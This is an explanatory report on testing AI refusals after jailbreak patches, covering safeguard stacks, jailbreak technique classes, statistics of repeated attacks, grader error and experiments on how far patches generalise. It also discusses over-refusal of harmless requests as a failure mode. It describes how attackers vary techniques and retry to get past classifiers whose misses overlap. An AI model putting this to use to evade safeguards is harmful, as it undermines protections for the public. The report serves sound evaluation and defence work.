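# Regression Testing and Red-Team Coverage of AI Refusals after Jailbreak Patches

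## Refusals, jailbreaks, patches and regression tests

AI developers train and configure their systems to decline certain requests, such as those for help growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer network. A deployed system's refusal behaviour is the pattern of requests it declines, whether the model itself declines or a filter around the model stops the exchange. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the system that gets it to give the forbidden help anyway. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it usually makes a patch, which is a change to the system that stops the prompt from working. The developer can then keep the old prompt as a pinned regression test, a practice borrowed from software engineering, and replay it against every later version to check that it still fails.

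OpenAI treats regression testing and new red-teaming as separate activities. *Path to Astra* (2026), its preview of the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, mentions regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered". It separately lists a new wave of red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model two days later, keeps the same division. In *Path to Astra*, "covered" means that the old jailbreaks still fail. Testing coverage, in the sense that matters for finding gaps, is the share of a defined set of attacks that anyone has tried. A company could block every old jailbreak and still have tried only a small part of that set.

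### How a system comes to refuse

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, to write a chain of software exploits for breaking into a bank. Several layers, together called the safeguard stack, stand between the request and a useful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes them in some detail.

The model may decline a request. During safety training, the developer gives the model many examples of harmful and harmless requests and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is likely to refuse the harmful ones. For biology, OpenAI drew the examples partly from real traffic and partly from synthetic cases built around threat scenarios. The model has nothing like a list of forbidden sentences, so it has to generalise to refuse harmful requests whose wording never came up in training,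 and sometimes it fails to.

A classifier is a separate automated system that works alongside the model and labels a prompt, an answer or the model's internal activity as acceptable or not. OpenAI describes a simple version for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, with one check on the input text and pictures, which can stop generation, and another on the finished picture before the user sees it.

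The exploit request goes through more steps. A fast topical classifier sorts messages by subject and sends anything related to cybersecurity or biology to a slower monitor, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety. The monitor places the content in a taxonomy of threats and blocks whatever falls in the high-risk part. While Sol writes, activation classifiers track numerical patterns inside it. If a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output until a further check is complete.

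Account enforcement is the slowest layer and works across conversations. A user who repeatedly sends variations of the exploit request may trigger an automated or human review, after which OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary, which the company makes stricter for users it has flagged as high-risk. The same prompt can therefore get an answer on one account and a refusal on another, which complicates any test run from a single clean account.

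Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar stack, but the user sees a different result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model.

No single layer catches everything, and adding layers helps less if they miss the same cases. On an evaluation set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases overall. Its recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on generated text. If those figures describe the same cases, and a case counts as caught when either check flags it, then two checks with independent misses would have caught about 95% (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). The actual figure is less than a percentage point above the better check alone, so if those assumptions hold, the two checks mostly miss the same cases.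 Overall recall was higher for biology, at 94.8%, but still below the roughly 99% that independent misses would give. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that a trick that gets past one layer is less likely to get past the next.

### Jailbreaks and attack routes

Companies define "jailbreak" slightly differently. The jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 card covers prompts that get around the model's refusal training, and OpenAI runs it without the full set of production safeguards. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic uses the word for any unusual prompting that gets around the safeguards as a whole. The wider meaning is more useful for a deployed system, because an attacker gains nothing from getting around the refusal training if a classifier then blocks the answer. For the same reason, a score for the model alone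 is not interchangeable with a score for the model and its safeguards together.

Jailbreak techniques fall into a fairly small number of broad classes. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, lists several: recasting the request as role-play, disguising it with coded language or translation, approaching it gradually over many turns, filling the conversation with made-up examples of an assistant complying, and adding odd strings of characters that interfere with the safety training.

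An attack route is one class of jailbreak technique, used for one class of forbidden request, through one channel such as chat, uploaded files or tools. Five classes of technique, four classes of request and three channels make 60 routes, or 180 if attackers can also combine techniques in pairs. The prompts within each route can be phrased in countless ways, so a developer who has patched one role-play prompt for malware in chat has covered only part of one route.

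Some jailbreaks span several cells of this grid. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI worries more about these than about one-off successes. It argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new trick at every turn.

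Testers differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. The security nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The outside red-teamers of GPT-5.6 first used a looser criterion, forbidden output on multiple examples, and OpenAI then triaged the results on longer tasks. A technique that works on half the requests could be universal for one tester and not for the other, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without the threshold used.

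### What a patch changes

A developer can patch any layer of the stack, and the choice affects what else may move.

Retraining is the deepest fix because it changes the model's weights, but the same weights produce everything else the model does. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added biology training data in places where previous models refused too little or too much. Sol blocked far fewer requests that should have been answered, an error known as over-refusal. The share of benign requests that were not over-refused rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for Sol, while the safety score on the most severe requests slipped from 95.8% to 94.3%. Sol is a new model, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the added data, though they do show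 that one update can reduce over-refusal and slightly weaken safety on severe requests.

Retraining a model can also disrupt its activation classifiers. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. A classifier patch that worked on the old model may need redoing for the new one.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a lighter way to alter a model's behaviour, which is to attach a small set of learned parameters to the existing model. On Gemma-9B, an open-weight model from Google, three known attack methods succeeded every time without the patch and never with it. The researchers had trained the patch on a general dataset of harmful requests, not on those attacks, which makes the result more interesting than a replay of known prompts would be. Still, three methods are a small sample of what attackers can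 do.

Retraining a classifier does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such change. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what it should and should not flag. They generated new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content (content that can be used for good or harm). In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85%.

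That update loosened a boundary, whereas a patch against a jailbreak normally tightens one and blocks some harmless requests near it. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these false positives. It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, so that a disguised harmful request has to look more benign to get through. A better classifier can improve this trade-off. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide cybersecurity margin and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

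Adding a rule is quicker. The rule may be a literal filter for a known string or a new line in the written policy that a monitor applies. A literal filter misses paraphrases and can also flag a message from a security researcher who quotes the string in a bug report. A policy line covers more cases, but how many depends on how the monitor interprets it, which the developer learns by testing.

The developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, without retraining the model. OpenAI uses the system prompt to hold its policy on when a model that operates a computer must ask the user for confirmation, and lists rapid updating as one advantage. But the new wording applies to every conversation that uses the prompt, including many unrelated to the jailbreak. It also helps only if the model gives it priority over the user's messages, and many jailbreaks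 try to undo that priority.

### The software analogy and its limits

Regression testing in software means re-running checks that used to pass, after a change, to see whether anything has broken. Engineers typically add a test whenever they fix a defect so that, as Real Python's *regression testing* puts it, the same fault "can never silently return". imbus' *The software testing technical terms* defines confirmation testing as the check, made straight after a fix, that the failure has gone. A pinned jailbreak prompt serves both purposes, because its first run checks that the patch worked and later runs check that the jailbreak hasn't returned.

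An ordinary bug might make a calendar program crash on 29 February 2028 because a line of code assumes February has 28 days. The programmer corrects the line and stores that date as a test. Testing this one date covers other leap days too, because they all go through the same corrected line, which anyone can confirm by reading the code.

To patch a jailbreak, developers usually train the model or classifier on more examples, which shifts the learned boundary between what the system answers and what it declines. The system then refuses the reported prompt, but developers have to run tests to find out which similar prompts it now refuses too, because nobody can read this off the weights. They can't test every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^250 prompts of just 50 fragments. Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try.

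A passed test is weaker evidence here than it would be for the calendar, for two further reasons. First, a model may respond differently to the same prompt on another try, so one refusal doesn't guarantee the next, and the number of repeats matters a good deal. Second, people try to get around a jailbreak patch, which they don't do with a calendar fix. When a patch stops one jailbreak, they look for another, often starting with small changes to the old one.

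The contrast with ordinary software is limited. Ordinary software also accepts more inputs than anyone can test, and security engineers are used to closing one hole and soon finding a similar one. The standard definition reproduced in imbus' *regression testing* includes a note that whether a set of regression tests is sufficient depends on the item under test and on the modifications to it. Some jailbreak patches also resemble a normal bug fix. If a classifier never received the text of uploaded files, connecting it to them removes an identifiable fault, and a test on one file is then good evidence about other files. But this fix only changes what the classifier receives, and the classifier still judges that text using a learned boundary.

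### Three failures

After a patch, or after a later update that had nothing to do with jailbreaks, the refusal behaviour can be wrong in different ways:

- The old jailbreak returns. A prompt that the patch had stopped works again, perhaps because a new model replaced the one the developer patched.
- A different route is open. The old prompt still fails, but another technique, or the same technique through another channel, gets the forbidden help.
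- Over-refusal increases. The system now turns away harmless requests that it used to answer.

A pinned regression test is a good way to detect the return of the old jailbreak, provided the developer runs it enough times and on the configuration that users get. It cannot detect other jailbreaks, because it only tries the stored prompt. A patch may only recognise that prompt's wording, in which case the test would pass on every run even though a lightly reworded version would still work.

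Pinned jailbreak tests are misleading about over-refusal. A system that refused every request would pass all of them, so a developer who watched only those results would have a reason to keep tightening refusals. Developers also need to test harmless prompts to detect this failure. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, pairs each prompt with a benign counterpart and gives every model one score for harmful content and another for refusing the benign requests. A developer can also pin harmless prompts and replay them after each patch.

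The open route can't be tested this way, because a regression test needs a stored prompt and nobody has found one for this route yet. The developer does have a record of past attacks. Suppose it holds 500 jailbreaks, all patched, and the current version of the system refuses every one. That is good evidence about those 500, but an attacker will probably try something else. How much we can infer from the passed tests about untested routes depends on how far each patch generalizes beyond the prompt that led to it, and on how the 500 jailbreaks were spread over the possible routes.

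## How much a passed regression test proves

Suppose a developer has patched 40 jailbreaks and saved each one as a regression test. After an update, the developer replays every prompt 10 times, and the system withholds the forbidden help in all 400 runs. This is good evidence that the update hasn't reopened the old jailbreaks on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about any single one of them. It has no bearing on jailbreaks outside the suite.

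### What a test has to fix

Say that test 17 replays a role-play jailbreak that once got the system to write malware in chat. Saving the prompt isn't enough, because the developer will want to run the same test next year and get a comparable result. It needs to record:

- the forbidden request, stated precisely enough to tell whether an answer fulfils it;
- the technique, meaning the full text of the role-play along with any earlier turns or attached files;
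- the exact system configuration, which includes the model version, the system prompt, the classifiers and their settings, the tools, the type of account and the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters into the model's choice of words);
- the grader, which is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as forbidden help;
- the number of runs;
- the pass threshold, or how many runs may go wrong before the test fails.

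The number of runs matters because a model's answers to the same request vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each, using five random seeds (starting values for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mix of refusals, partial help and full help, or at least two of these. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, the category changed for 5% to 12% of requests, though the grader caused some of those changes. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and self-harm requests were the most stable. Larsen used small models and plain requests without any jailbreak, so the percentages may not carry over to test 17, but they do show that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse consistently.

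Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, because the majority answer from three runs matched the majority from all 20 about 95% of the time. The majority is the wrong measure for a pinned jailbreak, though, because an attacker can discard nine refusals and keep the tenth answer.

For the same reason, a developer trying to prevent misuse needs a test that fails if even one run succeeds. Suppose the role-play works on half of all tries. If one success in 10 runs is enough to fail the test, the developer will catch the problem 99.9% of the time. If the test fails only when all 10 runs succeed, the developer will catch it 0.1% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreaking, uses the second rule to measure how dependable an attack is.

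### What 400 clean runs rule out

Let *p* be the chance that test 17's jailbreak works on a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such luck would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials in which no patient has a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for that purpose. When *n* is above about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

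For one test with 10 runs, the bound is about 26%, which is a weak guarantee. A jailbreak that works 10% of the time would go undetected in more than a third of such tests (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). To bring the bound for a single test below 1%, the developer would need 299 clean runs, or nearly 12,000 for the whole suite.

Pooling all 400 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the average success rate across these 40 tests. That average can be low even if one jailbreak often works. If the role-play in test 17 works 25% of the time and the other 39 jailbreaks never work, the average is 0.63%, which is within the bound. The developer can therefore report that the 40 jailbreaks work less than 0.75% of the time on average and that none of them works more than about 26% of the time, but not that each works less than 0.75% of the time.

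The pooled figure is most useful for detecting broad damage. If an update had weakened refusals so that each of the 40 jailbreaks worked on 1% of tries, the chance of 400 clean runs would be about 2%. Kaur (2026) defends clean results on these grounds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, calculates how far a result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure, but at 0.1% the single failure provides 1.7 times as much as the clean result.

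This arithmetic doesn't apply to an untested 41st route. If hiding the malware request in an uploaded spreadsheet worked every time but nobody had tried it, the 400 runs would have come out the same. Kaur makes the general point that clean results on prompts from one distribution put no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked.

The 40 jailbreaks are ones that somebody found and reported and the developer has since repaired, so they aren't a random sample of all possible jailbreaks. Even if they were, the effective sample size would be nearer 40 than 400, because running one prompt ten times reveals little about other prompts. The upper bound on the share of open routes would then be about 7% at best. FAR.AI did draw a random sample of combined techniques, which a later section describes.

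The formula also holds only if the runs are independent. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Larsen tested, gave identical answers on all five seeds for 73% of requests. Ten runs like that give little more evidence than one. If the deployed system uses a higher temperature, runs at temperature zero also test a configuration that no user gets.

A published result of "0%" is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. One success in 400 runs is 0.25%, which rounds to zero, but it means an old jailbreak still works. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of developers' published evaluations, which found that developers count in different units. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini covered tests that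 allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's Claude 2. The company reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer worse than a fixed refusal, but it had sampled five answers per prompt, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a bad one.

### Repeated attempts

If a jailbreak still works 1% of the time after a patch, the model would pass a ten-run test about nine times out of ten. But an attacker can try more than ten times, and over 100 independent tries, the chance that the jailbreak works at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

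In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. On one try each, none of the 50 got a harmful answer, so a suite with one run per test would have given the model a perfect score. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, an automated grader that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

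An average success rate doesn't show how many jailbreaks will work for an attacker who can retry. Two versions of the 40-test system could both have an average success rate of 0.5%. In one, every jailbreak works on 0.5% of tries, so an attacker who tries each one 100 times can expect about 39% of them to work at least once. In the other, one jailbreak works on 20% of tries and the rest never work, so the same attacker will almost certainly succeed with that one but with none of the others.

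In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a forecasting method. They fitted a curve to the distribution of success chances across 159 harmful requests. From this curve they derived that, when *N* is large, the share of requests that have still not succeeded after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). The exponent α is smaller when more requests have a chance of success close to zero, which means the attacker gains more slowly.

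A simpler method is to plug each request's observed success rate into the repeated-tries formula. Using 100 tries per request to predict the result at 1,000, this method was off by 12 percentage points on average, and its errors were always underestimates. The paper's method was off by 1.7 points. The simpler method fails largely because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that hasn't yet succeeded, no matter how many more tries follow. Anyone who concludes from ten clean runs that a jailbreak no longer works makes the same mistake.

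Real attackers don't match the formula exactly. Account enforcement may cut someone off well before the hundredth try, though spreading the tries over several accounts makes that harder. An attacker who revises the prompt after each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success can rise from one try to the next.

### Replays, rewordings and held-out attacks

An exact replay of test 17 checks only whether the old jailbreak works again. To test whether the patch covers more than the stored text, the developer can change the characters, the setting or the language while keeping the technique and the request the same.

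Reworded variants of a jailbreak add less evidence than the same number of independent prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. If the developer wrote 25 variants of each of its 40 jailbreaks, the 1,000 prompts would provide as much evidence as roughly 290 independent ones at that correlation, and about 77 at a correlation of 0.5.

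A held-out attack, one that played no part in building the patch, is a harder and more informative test. It can be static, such as a stored set of prompts that use a technique missing from the suite, or adaptive, such as a day-long attempt by an expert to break the system. Kaur points out that the expert's day counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

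One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that an expert would break a vulnerable system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. A failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. But if the expert would break even a sound system 85% of the time, a failed attempt multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The developer therefore needs to know how often the same expert succeeds against systems of known quality, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this.

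### How training spoils the stored tests

The same reasoning applies when a developer trains on its own tests. Suppose it retrains a classifier on data that includes the 40 pinned prompts and machine-made paraphrases of them. The new classifier may have learned what makes the requests harmful, or only how to recognise 40 familiar disguises. It would block all 400 runs in both cases, so the developer can't use the clean result to find out which kind of classifier it has.

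Some contamination is unavoidable because a patch usually starts from the reported prompt. Replaying that prompt can still detect the return of the jailbreak, but a clean replay is no longer evidence of wider robustness. Testing on fresh paraphrases doesn't solve this if the same program wrote the training paraphrases, because the new ones will probably resemble the old.

A held-out attack can also no longer serve as a held-out test once staff see that it works and build a patch from it. It becomes another pinned test, and somebody has to find a replacement. Holding back whole techniques is better than holding back randomly chosen prompts, because a random split leaves close variants of every test prompt in the training data.

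Kaur regards the declining usefulness of public test sets as a structural problem and proposes that independent bodies keep private collections of attacks under controlled access. Kaur also proposes that developers report the gap between success rates for familiar attacks and for held-out families of attacks. Both proposals are sensible, but Kaur doesn't measure how much a contaminated suite overstates a system's robustness. The overstatement probably differs a lot between a literal filter and a broadly trained model.

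### Comparing results before and after an update

Showing that a patch lowered the attack success rate requires comparing two measurements. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when such a comparison makes sense. They treat each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for patients in general. The two underlying quantities have to be comparable, and each measurement has to be accurate. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, because the two rates cover different periods.

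Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, which varies the model's sampling settings, succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for a rival method. But they generated 392 answers per request with their own method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. Most of the apparent gain came from taking many answers under settings that made them more varied.

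A patch can look effective only because the new test makes fewer tries per jailbreak. Suppose every jailbreak in a suite works on 2% of tries, both before and after an update. If the old procedure counted a jailbreak as successful when any of 10 tries worked, and the new one makes a single try, the reported success rate falls from about 18% to 2% even though the patch did nothing.

Changing the requests can have a similar effect. In a widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps. They judged that answering the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly violate it in seven and clearly not violate it in two. If a developer removes such prompts between versions, the attack success rate will drop. A growing regression suite has the same problem because each new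 jailbreak changes the average, so the developer should compare two versions only on tests that were run on both.

Testers can easily overlook the configuration. GPT-6 Astra's refusal boundary varies by account, so a tester whose account picked up a flag between two rounds could see more refusals even if the model hadn't changed. A configuration fault also complicated a retest of GPT-5.5, as a later section explains.

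The safest procedure is to run the old and new versions side by side, with the same requests, number of tries and settings, and to have one grader score all the answers. If the old version is no longer available, the developer can at least regrade its saved answers. Small improvements will still be hard to demonstrate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires roughly 3,700 prompts per version, and the invented suite has only 40.

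### Grader error

A grader can make two kinds of error. It can count a harmless answer as a success for the attacker, or it can overlook real forbidden help. If *a* is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes detected) × *a* + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − *a*).

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce attack success rates that aren't comparable. In one example, attacks on both systems actually succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. It reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it undercounts successes on the first and overcounts them on the second. An update that changes how a model words its refusals could have the same effect, changing the measured success rate even if the real one stays the same.

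Partial answers cause many grading errors. A model asked for malware may explain in general terms what malware is and how companies defend against it, which gives the attacker nothing useful. A crude grader that looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help" will still count that answer as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into less common languages. A grader of this kind gave the attacks a success rate of 96.0%, while one that scored the content of the answers gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

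Graders built on language models make this error too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated grader had marked as harmful and had people score them from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 2 meant the answer seemed to engage but redirected or held back, and scores of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of the answers harmful, or about 22%. Four other automated graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. Combining graders didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

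These answers were unusually hard to grade because the researchers kept only those that the first grader had flagged. On a more ordinary mix of answers, Larsen's two graders agreed 89% of the time. Their most common disagreement was still over whether an answer was a refusal or partial help, so a pinned test should specify how to treat partial answers, with examples.

In the 400-run suite, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of refusals would produce about four false alarms per update. Even a flawless system would finish with no flags only about 2% of the time, and the developer would be tempted to loosen the pass threshold. It would be better for a person to read every flagged answer, which is manageable for a suite of this size.

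Missed successes are harder to notice because nothing prompts anyone to look. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events whenever they report none. If the grader detects only 70% of real successes, the 26% bound for a single test rises to about 37%. The developer can estimate the detection rate by running the grader on old answers known to be harmful.

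### Paired tests on harmless requests

The 40 tests can't detect over-refusal, so the developer should pair each one with a harmless request that resembles it. The request paired with test 17 might use a similar role-play to ask how a company should respond to a malware infection. If the updated system refuses both, it may be reacting to the role-play rather than the request for malware.

The harmless requests should be close to the boundary that the patch moved. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), AI agents scored about 5% lower on average on a separate set of benign tasks after researchers added safety rules to their system prompts. Those tasks were straightforward, however, and a patch could allow them while blocking a security researcher's legitimate question.

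Refusals of harmless requests also vary from run to run, so these tests need repeats. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats refusal as a probability to estimate for each prompt, and the same approach works for harmless prompts. A simple version is to run each prompt 10 times before the update and 10 times after, and record whether the system usually answers.

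Suppose the system usually refused 2 of the 40 harmless partners before the update and usually refuses 9 afterwards. Because the prompts are the same, the developer can see that 8 went from answered to refused and 1 went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time. This would be fairly good evidence that the update had increased over-refusal, even though all 400 jailbreak runs were clean.

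## Experiments on whether a patch blocks attacks it was not built from

Researchers can measure how far a patch generalises by building it from some jailbreaks and testing it on others. In experiments so far, patches have usually blocked new versions of the attacks they were built from and been less effective against different techniques. Several patches also made models refuse harmless requests more often, which some experiments didn't measure.

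### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could patch jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples of them. They assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through, whereas much early work tried to build a safeguard that no jailbreak could beat.

They used three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In front of each they placed a guard, which is a classifier for incoming prompts. They then attacked these systems with six jailbreak techniques. The best of the five patching methods they compared was to retrain the guard, in these steps:

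1. The defender collects one successful jailbreak for each technique.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes a new one in the same style for a different harmful request. The defender repeats this to get 1,000 attempts per technique.
3. The defender mixes the results with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
4. The guard trains on this mixture until it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
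5. The defender resets the guard's blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as often as it did before the patch.

Peng and colleagues then tried the same six techniques on harmful requests that had not been used to build the patch. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. On a second test set, which they called out-of-distribution, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

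Much of the patch's effect came from the generated variants. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the variants with copies of the observed jailbreaks, keeping the amount of training data the same. Attacks on the retrained guard then succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on 1,000 generated attempts per technique. A developer who trains only on the reported prompt can therefore expect a much weaker patch.

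### How new the test attacks were

Every attack in the out-of-distribution set was an altered version of one of the six techniques in the training data. One technique hides the request inside another task, and the test version used a different task. Another encodes the request, and the test version used a different encoding. A third fills the conversation with examples of compliance, and the test version used more examples. The test versions of the other three added an instruction or some garbled, translated or encoded text.

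The researchers didn't hold any technique back completely, so the 93.6% reduction is evidence about attackers who modify a known technique, not about techniques missing from the training data. They also leave open what would happen if attackers knew how the patching worked and designed jailbreaks around it.

Even against modified techniques, a patch can leave a success rate high enough to matter to an attacker who retries. If an attack worked on half of all tries before the patch, a 93.6% reduction lowers its success rate to 3.2%, which still gives the attacker about a 48% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries.

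Over-refusal appeared to increase only slightly, but the test was easy. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat prompts, after removing inappropriate ones, and the guard had also been trained on prompts from WildChat. They acknowledge that this training may account for some of the good result. Ordinary questions like these are also much less likely to trigger a guard than, say, a nurse's question about lethal doses.

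Some of the generated training examples could make this problem worse. The paper shows one that copies the style of a jailbreak but ends up asking how to make a neighbourhood warning device out of household items. If such examples stay in the training data, the guard learns to block harmless requests because they are written like jailbreaks.

### What the patched system may have learned

Suppose a developer patches a jailbreak that hides a request for malware in a short story, and the system then refuses a new version with different characters. It may have learned to recognise the surface form, meaning the typical wording and layout of such prompts. It may have become resistant to the mechanism by which the story weakens refusals, which other jailbreaks may share. Or it may have become better at recognising the forbidden goal, which is malware, whatever surrounds it. These explanations lead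 to different predictions:

| What the system learned | Same technique, new wording | Different technique | Harmless request in the same disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Often works | Usually works | Often refused |
| Shared mechanism | Blocked | Blocked if it works in a similar way | May be refused |
| Forbidden goal | Blocked | Blocked | Answered |

A real patch can combine these. Another patching method tested in *Rapid Response* clearly relied on surface form, because it was a filter that matched patterns of characters. With one example per technique, the filter reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the retrained guard did. The guard had evidently learned more than wording, but it is unclear whether it had learned the mechanism or the goal, because all the test attacks shared both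 with the training data.

### Training on one kind of attack

Testing on different techniques gives a better idea of which explanation is right. *HarmBench* (2024), which compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, includes such a test. The researchers trained Mistral 7B against an algorithm that searches for odd strings of characters that make a model comply. The algorithm kept updating its strings during training, so the model had to resist attacks aimed at its current version, not just a fixed list.

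After this training, the algorithm succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant models of the period. All the other attacks also did worse than on a comparable model without the training. But the improvement was smaller for attacks that worked differently from the algorithm, such as those in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose.

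This fits the shared-mechanism explanation best. If the model had learned only to recognise odd strings, it should have gained nothing against attacks in ordinary prose, and if it had learned to recognise forbidden goals, its gains should have been more even. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for the standard instruction-following version of Mistral 7B. *HarmBench* treats this as preserving general performance, but MT-Bench isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

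*CHASE* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training the same starting model twice with the same settings. One version trained on attacks that another model had discovered by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The other trained on stored attacks from a single family, in which an attacker model refines its prompt step by step. The second version resisted that family well, but it reduced success rates across attacks by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the first version.

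The experiment shows that the choice of training attacks matters when everything else stays the same. *CHASE* presents it as a way to rule out a simpler explanation, that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work as well as the discovered ones. It can't rule that out, because the comparison attacks came from a single family and so weren't varied. A fair test would need an equally varied set from another source.

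Similarity between attacks is also hard to judge in advance. The single-family version fell furthest behind on three families of attack. One of these, like the family the patch was built from, uses an attacker model that refines its prompts step by step, so someone sorting attacks by method would probably have expected the patch to cover it.

### Training on many kinds of attack

If a patch mainly blocks attacks that work like the ones in its training data, then training on more kinds should help it block more attacks. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with three training sets built from the same harmful instructions. Two sets each disguised the instructions with a single technique, while the third used a variety of techniques. The varied set produced the safest model, and a wider range of harmful topics can't explain this because all three sets covered the same topics.

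One of the two techniques tested was already in the training set of one single-technique model, so only the other was new to both single-technique models. *TRIDENT* attributes the protection against new techniques to their similarity to ones in training, which again suggests a shared mechanism.

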